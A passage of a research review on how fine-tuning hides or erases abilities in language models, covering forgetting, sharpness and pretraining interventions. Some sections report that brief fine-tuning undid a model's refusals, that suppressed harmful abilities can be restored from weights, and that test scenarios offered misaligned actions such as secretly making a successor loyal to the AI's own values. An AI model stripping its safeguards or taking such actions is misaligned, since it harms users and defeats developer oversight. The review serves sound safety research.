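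### A thin layer over intact abilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They built some by compiling a program directly into the weights with a tool called Tracr, and trained others on strings generated by a simple grammar. In the main experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often a given letter (*a*, *b* or *c*) occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only *b*. Many of the fine-tuning strings contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

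If the model had rarely been asked to count b during pretraining, it took this shortcut, and its accuracy at counting a fell sharply. But a probe could still read the number of a's from its internal activity. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability. Jain and colleagues call this kind of change a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of an ability that still works. Retraining gave weaker evidence here that the ability had survived, because the model relearned to count a in about 3,000 iterations, only modestly faster than the 4,500 needed by a control that had first learned to count b. If pretraining had covered b well, recovery took between 100 and 1,000 iterations.

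They also fine-tuned small story-writing models to stop using plot twists. In two of these models, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as in a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 iterations of retraining on twists, the two models used them in 56% and 44% of stories, and the control in 31%. After 300 iterations, the figures were 69% and 81%, against 44% for the control. The two models had evidently kept something that helped them relearn twists, although the control also learned fairly quickly.

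These results depend on the learning rate. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at one-hundredth or one-tenth of the average pretraining rate, and the probes sometimes detected less of the old ability at the higher setting. The Olmo team's direct-answer fine-tuning used at least a quarter of the average pretraining rate, so the idea of a wrapper may describe ordinary fine-tuning less completely than it describes Jain and colleagues' experiments.

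### Spurious forgetting

In larger models, changing the prompt is sometimes enough to bring an ability back. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan showed this in a 2024 study of implicit inference, their term for how a model infers which task a prompt sets. *HyperRepair* (2026) lists their work among several studies suggesting that some declines come from how a model accesses and applies knowledge it has kept. If fine-tuning changes only which task the model infers, a prompt that points clearly to the old task can correct the inference, as in the earlier model of a learner that chooses between two kinds of writer.

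Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its name: spurious forgetting is a loss of performance in which the knowledge is still stored and can be recovered. They began with Llama 2 Chat, which complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After ten passes over ten examples designed to make it obedient, it complied with all of them. They then trained it for ten passes on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and its safety score rose from 0% to about 99%. Ten refusals can hardly explain which requests are harmful, so the model had probably kept its ability to recognise them. (A test made up only of harmful requests wouldn't reveal a model that had started refusing everything, however.)

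Zheng and colleagues' second experiment rules out relearning. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test for hidden knowledge, they took saved versions of the model, retrained each for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data didn't contain the tested facts, so the model could not have relearned them from it. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for versions saved during the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the version saved at the end.

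Keeping the knowledge accessible was harder. The early steps on the new task mainly undid changes from the first round of question training, and the layers nearest the input contributed heavily to this. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Replaying 20% of the old questions raised it to 77%. Freezing also makes new facts harder to learn. In a test where models had to learn a series of corrected facts, freezing one layer after the first batch helped, but freezing six layers throughout was worse than freezing none.

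### Collapse, recovery and erosion

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where forgotten knowledge comes back without the old examples that Zheng and colleagues needed. Like Zheng and colleagues, they used invented biographies, but they split the possible answers to each question, such as cities or employers, into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from one half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers from the other. Once a small model had learned both groups, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

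Recall of group A fell to 12%, partly recovered as training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined. At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer above the others in the same half for 86% of A's facts, as in the example of Boston and Nairobi. In a version with the feed-forward layers that language models normally have, recall of group A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and ended at 75%. Recall of group B fell little during the collapse. When the 500 new people had answers from both halves, recall of both groups declined only gradually, although the fine-tuning set was the same size.

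Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much simpler network, where they could work out the cause. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key for fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is a direction common to all keys, eᵢ is specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about hometowns, for example, share their wording and differ in the name. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get an internal state, rescales that state to a fixed length (normalisation), and applies a second matrix to score the possible answers.

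Because the keys overlap, a gradient step on a new fact also moves the internal states of the old ones. Any two keys overlap by about α, so each old state h moves at a rate of roughly

dh/dt = −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. If all the new answers lie in one half of the vocabulary, the error signals partly agree, and every state moves towards that half. This common part is quick to learn. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and there were 128 new facts, so the shared part of the error had a weight of 1/2 in every state, while a new fact's own error had a weight of only 1/128 in its own state.

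Normalisation makes the loss of old answers worse. If the part of a state that identifies its answer has length 1 and the shared shift grows from 0 to 3, rescaling the whole state to a fixed length shrinks the identifying part to 1/√(1² + 3²), or about 32% of its former size. At first this shrinking helps the network with the new facts, because it weakens the network's confidently wrong guesses about them.

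Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift starts to outweigh their correct answers too, so gradient descent reduces the shift. Because the old states share it, their correct answers return as well. In a version without normalisation, nothing reversed the shift and the collapse was permanent.

Erosion comes from the parts of the keys that aren't shared. Each new fact overlaps slightly, by chance, with each old one and pushes the old fact's state a little towards a new answer. These pushes differ from fact to fact, and nothing in training reverses them, so they build up for as long as the model makes errors on the new facts.

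The collapse and recovery therefore occur only when the new questions share structure with the old ones and the new answers are concentrated in a part of the vocabulary that the old answers don't use. When Palit and colleagues weakened either condition enough, the model forgot only gradually.

### A test in a pretrained language model

Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a billion-parameter language model, on new facts and tracked its recall of 422 other facts, 87% of which it initially recalled. The new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities, citizenships and languages in one run, and about real products and their manufacturers in the other. At intervals, the researchers copied the model and removed the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning. That direction held about 15% of the change by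 squared size. They tested the edited copy and then continued training the unedited model.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

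Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing, so the effect is specific to the strongest direction. The edit also lowered recall of the new product facts to 66%, but the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts. Earlier in training, when the unedited model had learned 66% of the product facts, it recalled only 72% of the old ones. The edit therefore recovered old facts that stopping training earlier would not have preserved.

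Without the edit, the model recovered old facts only in the run with invented people. A plausible explanation is that a product's name often hints at its manufacturer, so the shared shift kept helping the model choose among the new answers, and training never removed it. But the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model. They expect recovery to be weaker on ordinary data than in their simplified network.

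*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) also recovers lost abilities by editing the weight change, but treats the strongest directions as the ones that carry the new task. The two accounts are compatible if the same direction can both carry the new task and cause the loss of old abilities. The OLMo 2 edit suggests this is possible, since it restored old facts and removed new ones at the same time.

### Changes in topic and style

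A collection of specialist documents also has features that all its texts share, such as a subject and a way of writing. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured how much of the effect of fine-tuning comes from these. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as a million abstracts of biomedical papers. They also had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 web pages so that only the topic, the style or the facts changed. The difference in a model's loss between two versions shows how strongly it prefers one to the other. For style,

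ln [p(academic) / p(casual)] = loss on the casual version − loss on the academic version.

Topic and style accounted for most of the improvement on biomedical abstracts and most of the increase in loss on web text, while facts accounted for a small share of both. Much of the forgetting that Bethune and colleagues measured as a rise in loss may therefore reflect a change in the kind of text the model predicts, with less loss of factual knowledge.

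The model quickly learned to prefer biomedical topics and academic style. These preferences were strongest in the first ten or so tokens of a document, where 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts were enough to establish them. Training a set of weights less than 0.1% the size of the full model was also enough. Learning facts took longer and required more trainable weights. A higher learning rate strengthened the preferences but did not help the model learn more facts.

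Topic and style are sometimes hard to separate from facts, because a technical term belongs to all three. Zhang and Wu also measured only probabilities, so they can't tell whether the preferences are a shared shift inside the network.

### When hidden knowledge starts to disappear

Longer fine-tuning may remove an ability that survives a short run. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small models on strings from an artificial grammar, then continued training on strings that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped generating strings that used the missing rules, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt and use them to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

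Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to two ways in which weights can move. With the Adam optimiser, each step has a size of roughly the learning rate, η. If the steps all point the same way, the distance after t steps is about ηt. If their directions vary at random, it is only about η√t. Covering a distance d therefore takes

d/η steps in a consistent direction, and (d/η)² steps at random.

The new data consistently discourages the missing rules, so the model's behaviour changes quickly. It has no consistent effect on the network's internal representation of those rules, which degrades only through random drift. With a learning rate ten times lower, behaviour should therefore take ten times as many steps to change, and the representation should take a hundred times as many to decay. Both predictions held when Luo and colleagues tested learning rates that differed by up to a factor of ten.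 This may partly explain why Marek and colleagues saw less forgetting at lower learning rates, even when the models had learned the new language equally well.

The same order appeared in a small model pretrained on English and French and then trained only on English. Its written French deteriorated before step 100, but its internal representation of French did so only afterwards. If French text returned to the training data before step 100, the model recovered at once, but after that it relearned French much less easily. The 100-step threshold won't carry over to other models, but the result shows that hidden knowledge may not last long. In two code-writing models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues found a delay between the two losses only in some cases.

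### Where lasting damage occurs

In some fine-tuning runs, much of the forgetting comes from changes to the output embeddings, the rows of the final weight matrix that score each possible token. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code. They froze selected groups of weights during training to see how much each group contributed to it. In five of the six models tested this way, the output embeddings with the smallest gradients accounted for 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and freezing them did not harm learning of Korean.

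These were mostly the rows for tokens that the Korean text seldom or never used. When the network's final state is h, the gradient for token t's output row is

(pₜ − 1)h if t is the correct next token, and pₜh otherwise.

A token that never occurs in the new text is never correct, so every gradient step pushes its score down. These gradients are tiny because the token's probability, pₜ, is tiny, but Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, √v, plus a small constant ε. Even a tiny gradient then produces a nearly full-sized step, as long as it keeps the same sign.

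To reduce the forgetting, Han and colleagues raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone. ε scales each step by about √v/(√v + ε), so for an output weight with √v = 5 × 10⁻⁸, a typical value, the change lowers this factor from 0.83 to 0.0005. It removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, usually without making them worse at learning Korean. One of those models gave inconsistent results from run to run. An eighth, smaller model had broken down at its best learning rate for Korean, so they reported it separately at a lower one.

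Han and colleagues found that a model forgot more when more of the old test text consisted of tokens that were rare in the new data, meaning they occurred fewer than 1,000 times. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, this share was 34% and the loss on other text rose by 0.06 nats when the new data was mathematics. The figures were 56% and 0.08 nats for code, and 63% and 0.51 nats for Korean. The model and the number of new tokens were the same each time, but Han and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each dataset.

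When Han and colleagues tried to repair the damage by removing the drift that the unused rows had in common, they reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, and only 0.7% in OLMo 2 1B. The rest of the change in those rows seems to compensate for the drift, so removing the drift alone leaves a correction for an error that is no longer there. Palit and colleagues restored most of the lost facts in the same model, but they left the output embeddings unchanged and edited the other layers. They had also trained the model on short English documents instead of a new language.

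Forgetting doesn't always come from the same part of the network. When the models were trained on English instructions, whose vocabulary they already knew well, most of the forgetting came from other layers. When Han and colleagues trained one of their models on Korean, freezing the layers nearest the input, which had helped Zheng and colleagues, made the model learn less well and forget more.

### Does it matter if the knowledge is still there?

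Someone who sees only a model's replies cannot tell hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a model that learned to reason by training repeatedly on the same worked solutions. After a further stage of training on answers alone, its median response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for a model that had seen each solution once. Twenty gradient steps on correct solutions closed 97% of the performance gap, but the paper concludes that "the reasoning is gone in practice" for anyone who stops after the answer-only stage.

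The objection is right about users, who gain nothing from an ability that only a researcher could recover. But a developer who knows the ability is hidden can restore it with a few steps of training instead of another large dataset. Hidden abilities are also a security risk, because if safety training only suppresses a harmful ability, someone with access to the weights may be able to bring it back with little training. Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could do so by accident while training the model for an unrelated purpose.

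A weaker version of the argument from size is that a small dataset can transform a model's outputs while leaving most of its stored knowledge intact. The evidence often supports this for short runs. But in the experiments, this outcome depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and the content of the new data, and none of the experiments shows that the knowledge survives because the pretraining set was large.

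### What these tests can miss in large models

The tests are better at showing that knowledge has survived than that it has gone. If a model answers questions about facts that were not in the retraining data, it must have kept those facts. If it fails, a better prompt or a different edit might still have worked. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible information remained inside models trained to forget it. Models with higher readings generally needed fewer steps to recover the information. But the measure was little better than chance at predicting which individual facts would return, and a low reading didn't necessarily mean the information was gone.

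The cleanest experiments also rely on knowing exactly what a model learned in pretraining. Researchers can know this when they train a model on invented biographies, but nobody has a complete list of what a commercial model learned. Skills are harder to test than facts because practice on one mathematics problem can help with another, so a held-out half of the problems is never completely independent of the half used for retraining. An ability that nobody tested before fine-tuning could disappear unnoticed.

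Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with at most a few billion parameters, and often far fewer. Zheng and colleagues studied models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues studied models with up to 12 billion, but they measured only outputs and loss in the largest ones. Larger models may hide knowledge in the same way, but we still know little about how long that knowledge survives further training.

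## Experiments that change the pretraining instead

Most of the experiments so far started from a finished pretrained model and varied the fine-tuning. The argument from size also implies that the more text a model has already learned from, the less a given small dataset should change it. Marek and colleagues found the opposite in very small models, but they attributed this to a lack of spare capacity, which may matter less in large ones. Other researchers have changed the length, content or order of pretraining and then applied the same fine-tuning to every version.

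### Training towards and away from the pretrained model

Ji and colleagues derived elasticity and also looked for it in real models. They split a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts, trained a Llama model on one part after another, and saved a version after each. Each version then answered a set of new prompts. In the forward direction, they trained an earlier version on a later version's answers. In the backward direction, they trained the later version on the earlier version's answers, which should bring it closer to the pretrained model. The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, across three models, three datasets and three pairs of versions. Ji and colleagues conclude that pretrained models resist alignment.

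The differences average only 0.026, and the smallest is 0.0002, with no estimate of how much the losses vary between runs. A more serious problem is that the two directions use different texts. A model's expected loss on newly sampled answers is

entropy of the answers + KL divergence of the model from the version that wrote them.

Only the KL divergence measures how far the model is from its target. If earlier versions write more repetitive answers, those answers have lower entropy, which lowers the backward loss even if the model shows no resistance. Subtracting each version's loss on its own answers would have removed this problem. The later version has also trained more on this kind of material before the backward run begins, which could make similar text easier for it to learn.

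In a second set of experiments, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples and then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe replies in the other. The models trained on the most positive examples scored highest at first, but their scores fell fastest once the negative training began, then levelled off below those of the other models. Ji and colleagues call the fast drop "rebound".

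A model that starts with a higher score has more room to drop, so a faster drop is not surprising. It is harder to explain why the model ends up below one that started lower. In the one-weight model, a weight that starts higher can fall to the level of a lower one but never below it. One possible explanation is that a model also learns from favourable reviews how film reviews are written, so a model that has seen 10,000 of them learns more from each unfavourable one. The result doesn't fit the spring analogy, because more alignment data should make the alignment spring stiffer, and a model trained on 10,000 favourable reviews should therefore change less than one trained on 1,000.

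Only one of these experiments varied the amount of pretraining. Ji and colleagues repeated the rebound test on versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. With more pretraining, the positive behaviour disappeared faster at first and then more slowly. This fits poorly with the argument from size, because the same few negative examples had a larger initial effect on the model with more pretraining. Elasticity doesn't have this problem, because it treats the change as a return to pretrained behaviour. But the last version had only 1.5 times as much pretraining as the first, and all three came from a single run, so the later ones had probably also trained at a lower learning rate.

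A model can keep traces of fine-tuning even after further training restores its old behaviour. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B for up to 1,024 steps, then trained it in the opposite direction until it behaved as it had at the start. The probabilities it gave to the first dataset still depended on how long it had trained on that dataset. Models that had trained on it longer also relearned the behaviour it taught faster. These traces are compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards the pretraining text can't explain them by itself.

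### Longer pretraining can make a model fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved during pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving through all 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning on assistant conversations, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the version saved at 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It matched a version with half as much pretraining. The paper calls this catastrophic overtraining. The researchers chose the learning rate separately for each version, so a rate that suited one version better than another doesn't by itself explain the drop.

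More pretraining doesn't always make a fine-tuned model worse. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, more pretraining kept improving its answers, although it also lost more of its other abilities. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. By then it had been trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so it may not have reached the point where the decline begins. Sun and Dredze also fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B and found that more pretraining helped on tasks the model had not yet learned, although the benefit stopped growing at about step 424,000. More pretraining also made their fine-tuned models less sensitive to the wording of a prompt.

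To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the same amount of noise damaged its predictions of web text. Noise contains no data, so the relative sizes of two datasets can't explain this damage. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage after longer pretraining. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity to weight changes grows, so its score after fine-tuning still rises. Later the sensitivity grows faster, and the score falls. Even with the best learning rate for each model, long pretraining eventually led to worse predictions of web text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets, and to worse results on the fine-tuning task itself on two of the six.

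Springer and colleagues proved that a similar thing happens in a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also gives noise another way to do harm, because the network multiplies noise in one matrix by whatever it has learned in the other. For noise of size γ in a network of width d, the loss after adding noise changes by about

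2dγ²σ − σ²

with each new pattern. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. The weak patterns come last, so long pretraining eventually adds more fragility than knowledge. Adding a penalty that keeps the weights near their pretrained values can postpone this point during fine-tuning, but the network then learns the new task less well.

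### How the learning rate contributes

The saved versions of OLMo-1B differed in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens, because the learning rate fell throughout the run. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, published in April 2026, attributes the fragility to that fall, which makes the model sharper. Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their pretrained values, so the same fine-tuning step does more damage to a sharper model. Sharpness corresponds to the matrix H in the discussion of the elasticity theorem.

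The learning rate affects how sharp a region training can settle in, as an example with one weight shows. If the loss has curvature h, a gradient step at learning rate η multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore raises the limit on curvature from 20 to 200, which lets the model move into sharper regions. Language models train on random batches and usually with Adam, so this limit may not hold exactly for them.

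The April 2026 study estimated the sharpness of five language models by adding noise to their weights and measuring how much their predictions changed. Two of them, SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their sharpness stayed flat over those trillions of tokens, then climbed steeply once the rate began to fall. From that point, SmolLM3 also forgot much more after fine-tuning. This suggests that the number of tokens isn't the main cause. However, Hugging Face added instruction and reasoning data to the final phase of SmolLM3's pretraining, at about the same time as the learning rate fell, and the study doesn't claim to have proved causation. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished at a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained longer were still more fragile, possibly because a longer run also spends more steps at low rates.

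Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, provide stronger evidence because they changed the pretraining deliberately. They pretrained models of 20 million to 150 million parameters and tried to keep them out of sharp regions in three ways. They raised the peak learning rate, shortened the final period in which the rate falls, or used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM replaces the ordinary loss L(θ) with the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

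minimise over θ: the maximum of L(θ + ε) for ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

All three methods reduced forgetting at equal performance on the new task. In one comparison, models with 60 million parameters were pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on computer code. Fine-tuning raised the loss on web text by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining but by only 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, although the ratio of pretraining to fine-tuning data was the same. Lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of pretraining steps gave the lowest pretraining loss, but lowering it over the last 5% gave the best results after fine-tuning.

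SAM slows learning somewhat, so it might protect a model only by having the same effect as stopping pretraining early. Watts and colleagues therefore compared models with the same pretraining loss, and those trained with SAM still forgot less. This is also evidence that spare capacity isn't the whole explanation, because two models with the same size and pretraining loss should have roughly the same capacity left.

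They also took a version of OLMo 2 1B already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, once normally and once with SAM. The SAM version scored slightly lower before fine-tuning, averaging 42.9 against 43.2, but it lost 31% less after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on instructions. It did no better than the normal version on a music dataset, and Watts and colleagues don't know why. So a stage one-eightieth as long as the earlier pretraining considerably changed how much the model forgot later. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) goes further by leaving out the fall in the learning rate altogether, also with better results after fine-tuning.

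Sharpness doesn't predict forgetting precisely. In Watts and colleagues' tests, estimates of the damage based on H were usually too high, and the error was larger for models with longer pretraining. Such estimates are more useful as a rough upper limit on forgetting than as a forecast. This would be expected if fine-tuning moves the weights beyond the region where a first- or second-order approximation is accurate.

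### Returning faster and breaking more easily

Ji and colleagues report that a model with more pretraining returns to its pretrained behaviour faster, while Springer and colleagues report that such a model loses its pretrained abilities more easily. These findings seem to conflict, because the first suggests that the effects of pretraining are hard to undo and the second suggests that they are easy to undo.

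They may describe the same property. If longer pretraining makes a model's outputs more sensitive to changes in its weights, further training in any direction will change its behaviour faster. Training on negative reviews would then undo training on positive ones faster, and training on a set of conversations would damage unrelated abilities faster. The April 2026 study similarly describes overtrained models as more prone both to learning new features and to forgetting old ones. Ji and colleagues' tests on Qwen models of three sizes fit this reading, since the larger models reacted more strongly to both positive and negative data. A pull towards pretraining should have made the positive data less effective.

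The explanations do disagree about what happens to the loss on pretraining text during fine-tuning. If the pretraining data acted as a stiff spring, that loss would hardly change, and would change less the more text the model had been trained on. Springer and colleagues measured the equivalent of this loss directly, and it rose more after longer pretraining. A decisive test would train models that differ only in pretraining length towards a new behaviour and then back again. Sensitivity predicts that the longer-trained model will change faster in both directions, while elasticity predicts that it will be slow to leave its pretrained behaviour and quick to return.

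### Showing the small dataset earlier

A developer can change when the model sees the small dataset, rather than the amount of pretraining. In specialised pretraining, the developer mixes the fine-tuning data into pretraining as a small share of the tokens, repeats it many times, and then fine-tunes on it as usual. Researchers tested this in 2026 on a model with a billion parameters and three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering music, chemistry and mathematical proofs. The main pretraining runs used 200 billion tokens, so at a share of 5% the model went through the small collection about 33 times before fine-tuning.

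| Domain | Fall in loss after fine-tuning, compared with ordinary pretraining | Saving in pretraining tokens for the same result | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75-fold | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56-fold | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40-fold | 23% |

On proofs, the billion-parameter model did better than a model three times its size that had seen the proofs only in fine-tuning. The improvements in loss are small, but they save a lot of training because loss falls so slowly this late in pretraining. Test scores also rose, by up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in music theory. Models that had seen the domain data early also forgot less general text during fine-tuning, probably because they started closer to their target and needed to change less.

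The small collection was 1/667 the size of the pretraining set with either method, so that ratio can't explain the difference. Mixing does expose the model to the collection more times, adding billions of tokens of repeated domain text. But fine-tuning could repeat the collection for as long as it helped, and the ordinary models stopped improving after about five passes.

The most likely reason early repetition works better is that the rest of the batch acts as a regulariser, which discourages the model from memorising. When 98% of a batch is general text, a weight change that helps only with one proof is likely to make other predictions worse, so training tends to keep changes that help more widely. Fine-tuning on the small dataset alone includes no general text to discourage memorisation. A model that had already seen the music collection 33 times in pretraining still overfitted less in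 fine-tuning than a model seeing it for the first time. Mixing 10% or 20% general text into fine-tuning slowed the overfitting but did not close the gap.

Mixing the collection in early helps most when the material is unfamiliar to the model. In a separate test of English-to-Japanese translation with small models, the benefit grew from about 2% to 5% as the researchers reduced the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining from 10% to 0.1%. Early mixing hurts when the collection is too small for the length of the run. A share of 0.1% over 200 billion tokens is 200 million tokens, so the model sees a 3-million-token collection about 67 times and does worse than it would without the early exposure. With a 30-million-token collection, it was better to wait until the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining and mix it in at 1%, or about seven passes.

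The researchers could predict the turning point by fitting two curves. For T tokens of pretraining, the loss on new text from the domain is about

A·T^(−a) + C + B·T^b,

where a and b are positive. The first two terms are the loss on the repeated text itself, which keeps falling, and the last is the growing gap between repeated and new text. A larger share of domain data makes both change faster. With the 300-million-token music collection, a share of 10% was best for short runs but began to overfit after 50 to 70 billion tokens, and from about 240 billion tokens, 2% did better than 5%. More pretraining does reduce the best share for the small dataset here, but the reason is repetition, and a larger collection would not have the same problem.

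### Leaving text out of pretraining

Removing a subject from pretraining tests whether later training on a small dataset brings back knowledge the model already had or supplies it for the first time. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, leaving out text on a hazardous area of biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of later training on that subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The filtering did not noticeably affect the models' other abilities. The filtered models could still use information on the subject when it appeared in a prompt.

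The filtered and unfiltered models had read the same number of tokens, so the ratio of pretraining to fine-tuning data was the same for both after any given amount of later training. They differed in whether they already had the knowledge. Zheng and colleagues' model stopped refusing harmful requests after training on only ten examples, because it already had the relevant abilities. When the knowledge is missing, hundreds of millions of tokens may not be enough. This contrast is probably the clearest demonstration in real language models that teaching a model something new takes far more data than drawing out what it already knows.

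### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Text about a behaviour, rather than examples of it, can also change the model that fine-tuning starts from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used the same size of model and generated millions of articles, stories and textbook passages about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one set the AI acts as its developers would want, and in the other it doesn't. Whichever set they added made up about 1% of the training text. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to its own values.

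| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the generated text | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results are from before any fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues next fine-tuned all the models on 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two passes, and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The effect of pretraining persisted through this fairly large fine-tuning stage. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one pretrained on stories of aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary one 34%.

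That pretraining outlasted fine-tuning is only weak support for the argument from size, because most of the safety examples in the fine-tuning set dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests, not with an AI seeking power or deceiving its developers. They did little to oppose or replace what the stories had taught. The timing experiments are evidence against the argument. Tice and colleagues gave one model about 5.5 billion tokens of aligned stories spread over its whole training, and another only 500 million, in the last 1%. After fine-tuning, the first model chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. If every token counted equally, the stories should have had only about a tenth as much effect on the second model.

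Adding text to pretraining doesn't always change a model in the expected way. The model pretrained on stories of misaligned AI behaved better after fine-tuning than the ordinary model, perhaps because it is easier to train a model out of a bad behaviour that it represents clearly. Pretraining on stories of aligned AI also didn't protect against emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned on narrow harmful data. Their test is a simple choice between two options, and a model that picks the right one might still act differently during a long task. Their budget also allowed only one pretraining run of each kind.

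The best time to add such text is uncertain. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models that started receiving safety-related training text at different points. When the models generated text by ordinary sampling, those that started after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, including after fine-tuning on harmless data. Models that saw only safe text throughout were the least safe before fine-tuning. But with a sampling method that steers the model away from unsafe continuations, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best.

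### Changing the order

The order of pretraining can also determine whether fine-tuning affects one behaviour or several. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. Some networks saw both tasks equally often throughout pretraining. Others started with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an even mixture. Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to refuse one task and keep doing the other.

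The networks that had learned the tasks unevenly refused the intended task and mostly still performed the other. Those that had learned them together also began refusing the task they should have kept, because both tasks depended on the same part of the network. Disabling the second layer's attention in the unevenly trained networks reduced accuracy to 2% on copying the first symbol but left it at 99% on copying the last. In the evenly trained networks, disabling it reduced accuracy on the two tasks to 52% and 43%. Fine-tuning had attached the refusal to the parts the network already used for the task. This resembles the two-weight model of emergent misalignment, in which a change spreads to other requests to the extent that they share a weight.

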